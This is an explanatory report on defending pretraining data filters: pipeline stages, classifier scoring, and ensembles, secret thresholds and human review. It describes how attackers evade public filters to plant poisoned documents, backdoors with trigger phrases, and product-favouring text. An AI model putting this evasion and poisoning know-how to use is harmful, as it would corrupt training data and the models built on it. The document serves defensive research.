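# Ensembles, secret or randomized thresholds, certified robustness and human review as defences for pretraining data filters

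## How web text is filtered before training, and who tries to get past the filters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge in pretraining, a first phase of training in which the model reads trillions of words and learns to predict the next one. Most of those words come from the public web. A great deal of the web is spam, menus, gibberish and copies of other pages, so developers run every document past a series of programs that keep it or throw it away. Each of these is a data filter: a rule or classifier that decides whether a document enters the training data. (A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples how to sort new ones.)

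*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes every data filter as having two parts. The first scores a document, for example by how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article. The second decides whether to keep or discard the document, often by comparing the score with a threshold.

Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to get text into the training data. Several of the classifiers used as filters are public, so a person can test a text against them before posting it. An evading document is one that the developer would want to discard, written or altered so that the filter keeps it. A stricter filter lets fewer of these through but also discards more good text, and how much good text is lost to block them depends on how the filter works.

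### One page's route into the training data

Suppose a hobby beekeeper publishes a page about treating hives for mites with oxalic acid. A crawler has to fetch the page before any filter can act on it. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, but many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the next steps in unusual detail. The institute's engineers started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl pages, dating from 2013 to the end of 2024, and had 9.7 billion left before their quality filter removed any.

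The first step is text extraction, in which a program strips away the page's code, menus and adverts and keeps the running text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the output of two extraction methods, and the method that left less menu text behind produced a clearly better model.

Then come the rules, which are crude, cheap and concerned with the form of a page. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), on another large public corpus, sets them out as code: a page with fewer than 50 words goes, and so does a page where a single two-word phrase makes up more than a fifth of the characters. Penedo and colleagues discard a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, a figure they chose by comparing a better and a worse slice of the web and looking for where the two differed. *FLUX* (2026), a newer pipeline, also rejects any page that loses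 more than 5% of its text when the boilerplate comes out. The beekeeper writes in full sentences and has nothing to fear from any of this. Most pages do. These are the losses in the Olmo 3 pipeline, step by step:

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses (spam, adult sites) | removes 0.9% of all pages |
| Too short or too long | removes 40.4% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | removes 22.1% |
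| Repetition within the page | removes 12.5% |
| Boilerplate lines | removes 2.8% |
| Not English | removes 2.4% |
| Too many questionable sentences | removes 3.7% |
| Exact copies | leaves 12.8 billion pages |
| Near copies | leaves 9.8 billion pages |
| Passages repeated across pages | leaves 9.7 billion pages |

Renting computers for the whole run, up to deduplication, cost about $11,300, or a dollar for every 22 million pages. The cost of any defence that adds work per document has to be judged against that figure.

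Language identification also uses a classifier, a small public model that predicts a text's language and gives a confidence score. Olmo 3, FineWeb and FLUX all set the threshold for English at 0.65. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports losing about half of all documents at this step, compared with 2.4% for Olmo 3, presumably because the Olmo engineers ran this slow check near the end, after faster rules had removed most of the pages it would have caught.

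Deduplication removes copied text. About two thirds of the pages still in the Olmo 3 pool were exact duplicates, many from repeated crawls of the same site. The engineers then looked for pages whose wording overlapped by roughly 80% or more, and finally for long passages that recur across pages, such as standard footers. Deduplication also affects attackers, because it reduces a thousand copies of one text to a single document.

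The beekeeper's page now reaches the quality filter, which keeps documents that score high on a measure of quality, such as educational value. Olmo 3's engineers sorted pages into 24 topics and scored every page with a classifier they have since released. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% and repeated the highest-scoring pages, up to about seven times for the top 5%. A document that fools the classifier into giving it a very high score could therefore enter the training data several times.

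Harm filters, by contrast, remove documents that score high for toxic or dangerous content, and developers have published less detail about them. The simplest version is a word list. Penedo and colleagues recount that C4, an early public corpus, dropped any page that contained even one word from a list of bad words. Essential-Web allows up to ten such words and exempts pages that look like mathematics or code. *Dolma* (2024), on an earlier open corpus, describes toxicity filters that act on both whole documents and smaller pieces, so a page can lose a passage and stay in the corpus.

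### How a classifier turns a page into a score

Many quality filters run on fastText, a method that Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) built for speed and described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. It can learn from more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and for short runs of adjacent words. To score a page, it averages the page's vectors and feeds the average to a linear classifier, which only multiplies and adds. A final function converts the result into probabilities.

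With two classes, keep and discard, the arithmetic shrinks further. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that a fastText classifier for N classes never needs more than N numbers per word. When N is two, only the difference between the two numbers affects the outcome, so each word in effect carries one weight, positive if it is typical of good pages and negative if it is typical of bad ones. Write m for the average weight over the page. Then

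score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5, an average of 2 gives 0.88, and an average of −2 gives 0.12. Word order affects the score only within short runs of words, so shuffling the sentences of the beekeeper's page barely changes it. The score also doesn't depend on whether the page gives the correct dose of oxalic acid.

The weights come from examples. The positive examples for the Olmo 3 classifier were collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, together with answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The negative examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. What such a classifier learns is how the first kind of prose differs from the second. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, make this exact. If p_good is the probability of a document under the good examples and p_web its probability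 under the ordinary web, a perfect classifier gives it the score

score = p_good / (p_good + p_web)

A page can score high by resembling the good examples or by differing from the rest of the web, and it scores highest when it does both. Experiments on models trained with such filters suggest that "quality" in this sense is limited and closely related to similarity of style or subject.

The other common design trains the classifier on grades from a language model. The best-known case is FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value to school pupils. They then took an embedding model, a smaller language model that turns a whole text into one vector, and, without changing it, trained a linear formula to predict Llama's grade from the vector. Pages need a predicted grade of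 at least 3 to be included. On pages held back for testing, the classifier's decisions at that cut-off reached an F1 score of 82% against Llama's. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama graded 3 or higher with the share of all such pages that the classifier selected.

The last step is linear, as in fastText, but its input comes from an embedding model instead of a plain average of word vectors. The embedding model takes context into account, so "acid" contributes something different in a sentence about hives than in one about a robbery. This requires more computing power than fastText, which runs on ordinary processors. Scoring the 15 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

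More context does not make a filter better at its main job, which is selecting text that trains good models. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compares quality filters by how well models perform after training on the text each filter keeps. fastText did better than every alternative, including a classifier on embeddings, and the final pipeline keeps the top 10% of documents by fastText score. A filter that does well in this comparison can still be easy to fool. Both fastText and embedding classifiers remain in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its model's training data and notes that the filter removes about 92% of the original corpus.

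### Opposite errors

Too high a score has opposite effects in quality filters and harm filters. If a quality classifier scores the beekeeper's page too high, the filter keeps the page, which does no harm unless the page is bad. If a toxicity classifier scores it too high because it mentions acid and killing so often, the filter removes a good page.

| | Quality filter | Harm filter |
|---|---|---|
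| Keeps a document when | the score is high | the score is low |
| Becomes stricter when the threshold | rises | falls |
| Loses good text when | good documents score too low | good documents score too high |
| Admits an evading document when | its score is too high | its score is too low |

The term "false positive" is confusing here because a positive means "keep" in one column and "remove" in the other, so it is easier to count the documents that the filter keeps. The pass rate is the share of a given kind of document that the filter keeps. Retention is the pass rate of good documents, and the good text lost is one minus retention. If a filter keeps 950 of 1,000 good pages and 300 of 1,000 evading ones, retention is 95%, the good text lost is 5%, and the pass rate of evading documents is 30%. These figures are the same whether a high score means "keep" or "remove".

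The figures depend on which text the developer counts as good. FineWeb-Edu's filter removed 92% of all the text, but much of what it removed was mediocre. It also removed some text because of its subject. Penedo and colleagues found that the filter reduced the share of text about business, entertainment and travel and increased the share about education, history and politics. A developer who wants a model that knows about films should count the lost film reviews as good text.

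### What the attacker can and cannot know

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a realistic attacker who uses the web like anyone else and has no access to the developer's code, data or model. The attacker does have the published filters, and can run them unobserved on their own machine as often as they like, at almost no cost.

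Public filters are more useful to an attacker the more closely they resemble the developer's own. *Olmo 3* comes with its classifiers and rules, so an attacker can test pages against most of that pipeline in advance. Commercial developers tend to treat their methods as trade secrets, as Penedo and colleagues complain, so an attacker targeting them can use public filters only as a stand-in for the real ones. Even when the classifier is known, the attacker may not know what score a page needs to pass. A cut-off such as "the top 10%" depends on the scores of every other page in the crawl, whereas FineWeb-Edu uses a fixed threshold of 3.

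The attacker also cannot choose which pages a crawler visits, or be sure that an extraction program will keep the text, but can compensate by making many attempts. Many websites let strangers post comments, and software can post them automatically. Graf and colleagues therefore treat the success of each attempt as a probability, and estimate that an attempt on a sampled page has a little over a one in a thousand chance of ending up in the training data.

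Pretraining filters resemble spam filters, but people trying to get past them get much slower feedback. A spammer can open an account with the mail provider, send a test message, and see within minutes whether it reached the inbox. If it didn't, they can change a few words and try again. A pretraining pipeline doesn't report whether it kept a particular document. The web crawls used for Olmo 3 end in December 2024 and the report on the model appeared in December 2025, so an author whose page was in the last crawl waited about a year even for indirect evidence. If the dataset is eventually released, anyone can search it for their own text.

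Email providers learn every day from users who press a "report spam" button. Developers who filter training data get no such reports, so when a bad document slips into a training set of several billion, they may never learn that the filter has failed.

### Motives, and the 250-document result

One reason to get past the filters is to make future models repeat a story or recommend a product to their users. Graf and colleagues tested this on small models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by adding text to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When such text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured name in 71.5% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. At 0.001% the figure was still 63.7%. Later training on instructions and chat removed most of the effect,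 leaving the largest model within about three percentage points of its clean counterpart.

Other attackers want to damage the model itself, for instance by making it answer questions on certain topics with nonsense or comply with requests it should refuse. If they plant a backdoor, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger phrase appears, so ordinary tests will probably miss it.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, inserting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. Each poisoned document contained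 ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, counting repeats and variations in the amount of clean data.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, roughly how unpredictable the model's output is, after the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text, and the poisoned models ended training with rises above 200. The success of a second backdoor, which made an existing model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share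 of the data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes the result as covering simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than a behaviour such as stealing data. A more important limit for data filters is that Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, so their figure of 250 counts only documents that have already passed every filter. If one in ten of an attacker's documents gets crawled and kept, the attacker has to place 2,500. A better filter can raise that number, which helps more when the attacker needs a small, fixed number of documents than when the attacker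 is already flooding the web.

Some artists and website owners have begun to serve crawlers bad text on purpose, in protest at AI companies taking their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 931,640 Reddit posts and identified 3,312 actions against AI. In the communities devoted to the dispute, only 4.6% of the actions involved data poisoning. The tools used include crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and poisoning services, which give it fluent text or code with deliberate mistakes. The study found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in the released FineWeb, and in its tests much of this output could get past public pipelines. An attacker who tests text against the filter beforehand is harder to stop than a tarpit operator, who mainly wants to waste a crawler's time and may not care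 whether the pages pass a quality filter.

### Four ways to make evasion harder

Researchers developed most of the defences below for image classifiers, malware detectors or other text classifiers, and have rarely tested them on a real pretraining pipeline.

A developer can combine several differently trained classifiers into an ensemble, hoping that a document made to fool one of them will not fool the rest. The developer can also keep the threshold secret, or draw it at random for each document or each filtering run, so that a good score in an attacker's own tests no longer guarantees admission. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a similar random element in GPT-3's data filter, but its purpose was to let in some variety. Certified robustness means using a classifier with a mathematical proof that changing up to a certain number of words, the certified radius, cannot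 alter its decision on a given text. People can also read the documents whose scores fall near the threshold, where the classifier's decisions are least reliable.

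## Measuring a defence by good text lost and attacker effort added

A developer choosing between these four defences needs to know how much good text each one discards and how many more documents each one forces an attacker to place.

The first is one minus retention. The second is the effort multiplier:

effort multiplier = pass rate of evading documents before the defence / their pass rate after it

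Suppose a filter lets through 30% of evading documents, and a defence cuts that to 6%. An attacker who used to place 1,000 documents to get 300 into the training data now has to place 5,000, so the multiplier is 5.

Because the new pass rate is the denominator, the same percentage-point gain in blocking produces a larger multiplier when fewer documents still pass. Raising the share of blocked documents from 50% to 59% gives a multiplier of only 1.2, while raising it from 90% to 99%, also a gain of nine points, gives a multiplier of 10.

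Either figure alone is not very informative, because discarding documents at random also raises attacker effort. A developer who randomly discarded half of all documents would get a multiplier of 2 without a classifier, but would lose half the good text. In general, random discarding gives a multiplier of one divided by retention, and a defence needs a higher multiplier than that at the same retention to be worth the computing it uses.

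The result also depends on which filter the test documents were written to fool. A new filter may catch many documents written to fool the old one, but an adaptive attacker, who knows the new defence and designs against it, may still get almost as many documents through as before. A multiplier measured only on old documents is therefore likely to be too high. On the other hand, the multiplier is based on document counts, so it leaves out any extra time or money the defence makes an attacker spend on each document.

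### A thousand documents among a billion

Evading documents are very rare, which distorts intuitions about what makes a good filter. In a crawl with a billion good documents and a thousand evading ones, each additional percentage point of good documents lost is ten million documents.

In a corpus of a billion good documents and 1,000 evading ones, a defence might cut the pass rate of evading documents from 30% to 3%, an excellent multiplier of 10, while lowering retention of good documents by one percentage point. It would stop 270 evading documents that would otherwise have got in, but it would also discard ten million good ones, or about 37,000 for every evading document stopped. To bring that ratio down to one to one, the defence could discard only 270 good documents.

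The defence can still be worth using. Without it, 300 evading documents get through, more than the 250 that were enough for a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. With it, 30 get through, and in those experiments even 100 were too few. The defence removes ten million good documents, which is 1% of the good text. Whether losing them would make a model worse is a separate question.

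Developers also can't count on noticing the damage later. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) planted texts that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, so that dataset owners could find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. This worked with fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens and did not significantly change the models' benchmark scores.

### How many attempts an attacker needs

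An attacker who wants n documents in the training data, and whose attempts each succeed with probability p, needs on average

attempts = n / p

Graf and colleagues estimated p for comments posted on other people's web pages. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. To avoid harming live sites, they swapped their own question-and-answer pairs, each about 37 words long, into archived copies of pages that already had comments. Then they ran the pages through text extraction and the Olmo 3 filters.

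| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules on form | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | about 0.13% |

The three filtering stages together let through 5.5%. For 250 documents, the attacker needs 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempts.

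Halving the filters' pass rate, from 5.5% to 2.75%, only doubles the number of attempts needed, to 380,000. Any defence's effort multiplier scales the number of attempts in the same way, whatever the other stages do. Since software does the posting, doubling the attempts may require little more than running it for twice as long. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to a million pages to be within reach of automated commenting, so a multiplier of 5 would leave the attack within that range, while a multiplier of 10 would put it beyond.

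The figure of 190,000 page visits is uncertain. It includes the 96.6% of pages without a comment section, and an attacker who skips those needs only about 6,300 comments to appear. But many comment sections require an account. In a larger count by the same team, under a quarter of the pages with comments let strangers post without one, and if the attacker can use only those pages, the number of visits rises above 800,000. The estimate also covers a single pipeline and uses Common Crawl as a proxy for commercial developers' own crawlers. The multiplier is more reliable than the total because these uncertainties mostly cancel out when the same attack is tested on the pipeline with and without a defence.

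The filters' reaction to the poison seems to explain very little of the 5.5%. Pages with their natural comments got through at a rate of 7.2%, and the team found no significant effect from replacing those comments with poison. The filters score whole pages, and a few dozen words barely change a long page's score. The quality filter let 47.1% through, so its multiplier against this attack is 2.1, close to that of a coin toss. The team also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived. Survival did not rise significantly, probably because the rest of the page determined whether it passed.

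Another of their tests shows how much a multiplier can depend on the attacker's aim. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages that had passed every filter, and checked how often the poison survived. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of pages. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore has a multiplier of about 83 against the gibberish attack and 1.5 against the company claims. The 250-document result came from a gibberish backdoor, so rewriting would make that attack much harder, but it would do little against someone who wants future models to recommend a product.

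### Poisoned text and real documentation in public pipelines

An attacker who controls a whole page can shape everything the filter sees. Zhang and colleagues tested such text from tools already deployed against AI crawlers. In August 2026 they collected 2,000 responses from a poisoning service called Poison Fountain and sorted them into 968 texts and 1,003 pieces of code, excluding the few that were mixed or unreadable. People checked a sample and found errors, such as invented facts or broken logic, in about two thirds of it. The team also generated 6,000 pages with two crawler tarpits, Nepenthes and Iocaine.

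They rebuilt four public pipelines and ran everything through them: FineWeb, C4 and DCLM (the pipeline of *DataComp-LM*) for text, and StarCoder2 for program code. What makes the study useful is its controls. Since most Poison Fountain text reads like software documentation, the team took 2,000 pieces of genuine documentation of similar length from seven open-source projects. They added 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl and 2,000 documents that FineWeb had already accepted. These are the pass rates:

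| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

The first two rows matter most. Under FineWeb, poisoned text passed more than forty times as often as the real documentation it resembles. Under C4 the two passed at similar rates, so against Poison Fountain that pipeline works about as well as random discarding. DCLM let through about one poisoned text out of 968 and about four real ones out of 2,000, which is too few to tell the two pass rates apart. The Poison Fountain row alone would give DCLM a multiplier of 1,000 compared with no filtering, but DCLM kept only 0.2% of the real documentation.

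Comparing poisoned text with the raw crawl would also mislead. Poison Fountain text passes the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the average web page, but only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, and the pipelines discard the rest because of their language alone.

In these tests, page format strongly affected whether a text passed the filters, and no pipeline removed text because it was incorrect. One formatting rule accounted for most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed, but it removed an even larger share of genuine documentation. When the team changed the format of tarpit pages but kept the same kind of text, the pass rate under FineWeb ranged from almost zero to more than 90%.

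Learned classifiers were no better at this. DCLM's quality classifier, applied without the rest of the pipeline, passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb documents, 1.21 against 1.14, though both are far below its threshold of 3.

The code filters kept poisoned code about as often as ordinary code. StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of unfiltered source files from GitHub. This comparison assumes that someone uploads the poisoned code to a public repository, where StarCoder2 gets its data. Zhang and colleagues also tested three poisoning attacks from earlier research, pairing each poisoned document with its clean original. The pass rates of the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage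 points.

Rebuilt pipelines may behave differently from the originals, but one result can be checked against a real dataset. Common Crawl had captured 36 pages from a Nepenthes maze in two crawls that went into FineWeb. The rebuilt pipeline kept 3.0% of archived pages from that maze, which predicts about one survivor, and the team found only one tarpit page in the released dataset. A single page is weak confirmation, and the check does not cover Poison Fountain, which did not exist when those crawls took place. There is also no sign that the makers of these tools tuned their output against the filters, so the pass rates probably understate what an adaptive attacker who writes a whole page could achieve.

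### What the lost text is worth

A filter that keeps a share k of a D-token corpus leaves k × D tokens to train on. If the developer planned to train on more tokens than that, they have to repeat some text. The harm from losing text is then the difference between training on new text and training on repeated text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured that difference on models of 23 million to 361 million parameters. They trained each model on text repeated up to 16 times and found how much fresh text would have produced an equally good model. For example, if reading 100 billion tokens twice is as good as reading 190 billion fresh tokens once, each repeated token is worth 90/100, or 0.9, of a fresh one. Tokens in the second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens each. Repeated tokens lost value with further passes, falling to half the value of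 fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models trained on 300.

Their results also give a price for a defence. Write R for the number of passes, and keep the size of the model and the length of training fixed. The harm from repetition, measured as extra prediction error compared with an equally long run on fresh text, then grows roughly as

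harm ∝ (R × (R − 1))^1.07

If a developer already makes four passes over its text, a defence that discards 1% of the text raises that to 4.04 passes and increases the harm from repetition, which is already small, by about 2.5%. A defence that discards half the text raises it to eight passes, and the harm grows about fivefold. Losing the ten million documents in the earlier example would therefore do little harm, provided they were a fair sample of the corpus. The formula comes from small models, though, and model size can matter. When Chai and Xiong held the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

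Other work also finds that the first repeat has little downside and later ones have more. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports this for Wikipedia text, and *Recycling the Web* (2025) limits repeats to four in its main experiments. But *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could train 15 to 20 times on a scarce collection mixed with plenty of fresh text.

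A very strict quality filter produced a worse model than a looser one in a long training run. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents with DCLM's classifier and mixed the top-ranked ones with ordinary web text. The top 1% came to only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model with the top 1% had a loss (prediction error) of 2.80 on the kind of text that the classifier treats as good, compared with 2.33 for the model with the top 10%. In shorter runs, up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% did better than the top 10%. A threshold that suits a short run can therefore discard too much useful text for a long one, and a developer who raises the threshold to keep attackers out sacrifices more model performance as training gets longer.

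Taken far enough, this argument becomes a case against using quality filters at all. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. An English filter alone left 28.2% of the text, the RefinedWeb rules left 13%, and the full DCLM pipeline left 2.1%. A training run of the same length therefore had to repeat the DCLM text almost fifty times as often as the unfiltered sample. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

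It will be a while before anyone can apply this to the whole web. Mohri and colleagues project that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, no filtering starts to beat the RefinedWeb rules at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about two thousand times the largest training run they cite. Large models coped well with junk, including random strings and pages with the words shuffled. The exception that matters here is false statements in otherwise normal text, which the team expects would teach a model falsehoods if there were enough of them. They did not test this, but in a small study of four subjects they found that web documents supporting the correct answer to an exam question outnumbered those contradicting it by at least twelve to one.

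If they are right, developers with a great deal of computing power will have less and less reason to filter for quality, and their main remaining reason will be to keep out false or poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that today's quality filters do this poorly.

### Losses that fall on particular subjects

The lost 1% is rarely a representative sample of the good text. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Each selection was large enough that no text had to be repeated, so any damage came from which text the filter selected. Scores on school science questions mostly rose as the filter got stricter. But with some reference collections, the strictest filters produced models that were worse at predicting the text the classifier was trained to treat as good, and some were worse than a model trained with no quality filter.

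To find out why, the team split one reference collection into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, the models improved on the highest-scoring part and got much worse on the lowest-scoring part, which was most like the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues think that much of that part is poorer text, and conclude that a quality filter is useful for removing bad material but much less useful for picking out a tiny subset of the best. Still, a developer who looked only at the science questions would have seen no loss. Developers need to measure retention separately for each kind of text they care about, including plain and unfashionable writing.

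Harm filters also remove good text on neighbouring subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for instance, removes whole documents related to biological threats, and a document about a dangerous virus may also contain much ordinary biology. Recall and precision are the usual measures of this trade-off. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, or one minus its pass rate. Precision is the share of removed text that was unwanted. Lowering a harm filter's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

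In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to get the same recall with less damage by classifying each token in context instead of whole documents. Their filter either keeps an unwanted token as context without training the model to predict it, or replaces it with a blank. On the beekeeper's page, this filter could drop the instructions for handling oxalic acid and keep everything about bees.

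The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to preserve. Models with 521 million parameters were trained on text from which the filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering by token reduced ability in biology less than filtering by document. With token filtering, the largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, were as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on other sciences.

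Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of a poor classifier. Randomly flipping even a small share of its labels made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes far more than necessary. With larger models, this gave a better balance between what the model lost and what it kept, but it also made the models worse in all areas.

Precision is useful in that setting because medical text is common. When evading documents are as rare as a thousand in a billion, almost everything a filter removes is good text, so precision stays close to zero at any threshold. Researchers can still compare defences by retention and the effort multiplier.

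Nobody in the medical experiments was trying to get past the filter, so the factor of seven thousand doesn't measure how much effort the filter adds for an attacker. Filtering by token could remove the 37 words of a poisoned comment and keep the rest of the page, but only if the filter recognised those words. That would be harder than recognising medical terms, because a false claim that pilots prefer one make of aircraft contains only ordinary words.

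## Rules for combining several classifiers

A developer who runs several classifiers on every page needs a rule for the pages on which they disagree. The filter can admit a page if any classifier admits it, if a majority do, or only if all do. For security, this rule matters more than the number of classifiers, because when one admission is enough, each added classifier gives an attacker another chance to get a page admitted.

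### Pass rates when classifiers err independently

Let p be one classifier's pass rate for some kind of document, and suppose that n classifiers share this pass rate and make their mistakes independently. If all of them must admit a document, the ensemble's pass rate is

p^n

If any one may admit, the ensemble discards a document only when every classifier rejects it, which gives

1 − (1 − p)^n

A majority of three admits a document when exactly two classifiers do, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

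3p²(1 − p) + p³

The formulas apply to both good and evading documents, with a separate p for each. Suppose every classifier passes 80% of good documents and 40% of evading ones. Each ensemble's effort multiplier here is relative to a single classifier.

| Rule | Good documents kept | Evading documents kept | Effort multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 80% | 40% | 1 |
| Two, both must admit | 64% | 16% | 2.5 |
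| Three, all must admit | 51.2% | 6.4% | 6.25 |
| Two, either may admit | 96% | 64% | 0.63 |
| Three, any may admit | 99.2% | 78.4% | 0.51 |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 35.2% | 1.14 |

Adding a second classifier cuts the attacker's pass rate by more than half if both must admit a document, and raises it by more than half if either can admit it alone. A third classifier moves each result further in the same direction. Requiring both to admit a document also loses a fifth of the good text that one classifier would have kept. However, it forces the attacker to submit 2.5 times as many documents to get the same number through, compared with 1.25 times as many if a fifth of all documents were discarded at random.

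The majority rule improves both figures a little, because each classifier is right more often than wrong about both kinds of document. With five classifiers, the majority keeps 94.2% of good documents and 31.7% of evading ones. The rule only helps against evading documents if each classifier rejects more than half of them. If each classifier passes 60% of them, a majority of three passes 64.8%, and adding more classifiers raises that share further. An attacker who can test pages against public classifiers may well get more than half of them past each classifier.

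A developer can also average the scores. A page that scores 0.95 with one classifier and 0.15 with another averages 0.55, so it passes a threshold of 0.5 even though the second classifier alone would have rejected it. An attacker can therefore make up for a bad score from one classifier with a very good score from another. Averaging has no simple pass-rate formula, because the result depends on how far each score is from the threshold.

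Ordinary pipelines are already all-must-admit ensembles. The 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments that survived filtering in the tests by Graf and colleagues is the product of three stages' pass rates. Multiplying them doesn't assume independence, because each rate covers only the pages that had passed the stage before. For any chain of filters,

pass rate = (rate at filter 1) × (rate at filter 2 among pages that passed 1) × (rate at filter 3 among pages that passed 1 and 2)

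The benefit of adding a filter depends on how many evading documents it catches that the existing filters miss. Its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that number.

### When the same documents fool every classifier

Classifiers that learned from similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. A simple way to include this is to suppose that on a share c of documents all the classifiers decide as one, and that on the rest they decide independently. Then, for any of the three rules,

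pass rate = c × p + (1 − c) × (pass rate under independence)

With two classifiers, c is the correlation between their decisions. It can differ between good and evading documents, and the difference is what counts.

The worst case for the developer is when c is 1 for evading documents and 0 for good ones. Every evading document that fools one classifier then fools them all, so 40% pass under every rule. The all-must-admit pair raises the developer's loss of good documents from 20% to 36%, yet the attacker doesn't have to place any extra documents.

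Partial overlap is more realistic. If c is 0.5 for evading documents, the pair passes 28% of them, a multiplier of 1.4. If c is two thirds, the pair passes 32%, a multiplier of 1.25, which is the same as random discarding would achieve for the same loss of good text. If c is higher than that, adding the second classifier works less well than random discarding.

Shared mistakes also change which rule is best. In the worst case above, admitting a document when either classifier accepts it keeps 96% of good documents and still only 40% of evading ones. If the second classifier can't catch anything the first one misses, the developer can still use it to recover good documents that the first one rejects.

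Unlike the attacker considered so far, an attacker with access to one of the classifiers can revise a document until that classifier admits it. Under the any-may-admit rule, the document is then certain to pass, however good the other classifiers are. If all classifiers must admit it, it passes 40% of the time with two classifiers and 16% with three. Under a majority-of-three rule it passes 64% of the time, because only one of the other two has to admit it. These figures assume that revising a document for one classifier does not make the others more likely to admit it, and they would be higher if it did. If every classifier is public, the attacker can revise against all of them at once, and the ensemble only adds to the attacker's work on each document.

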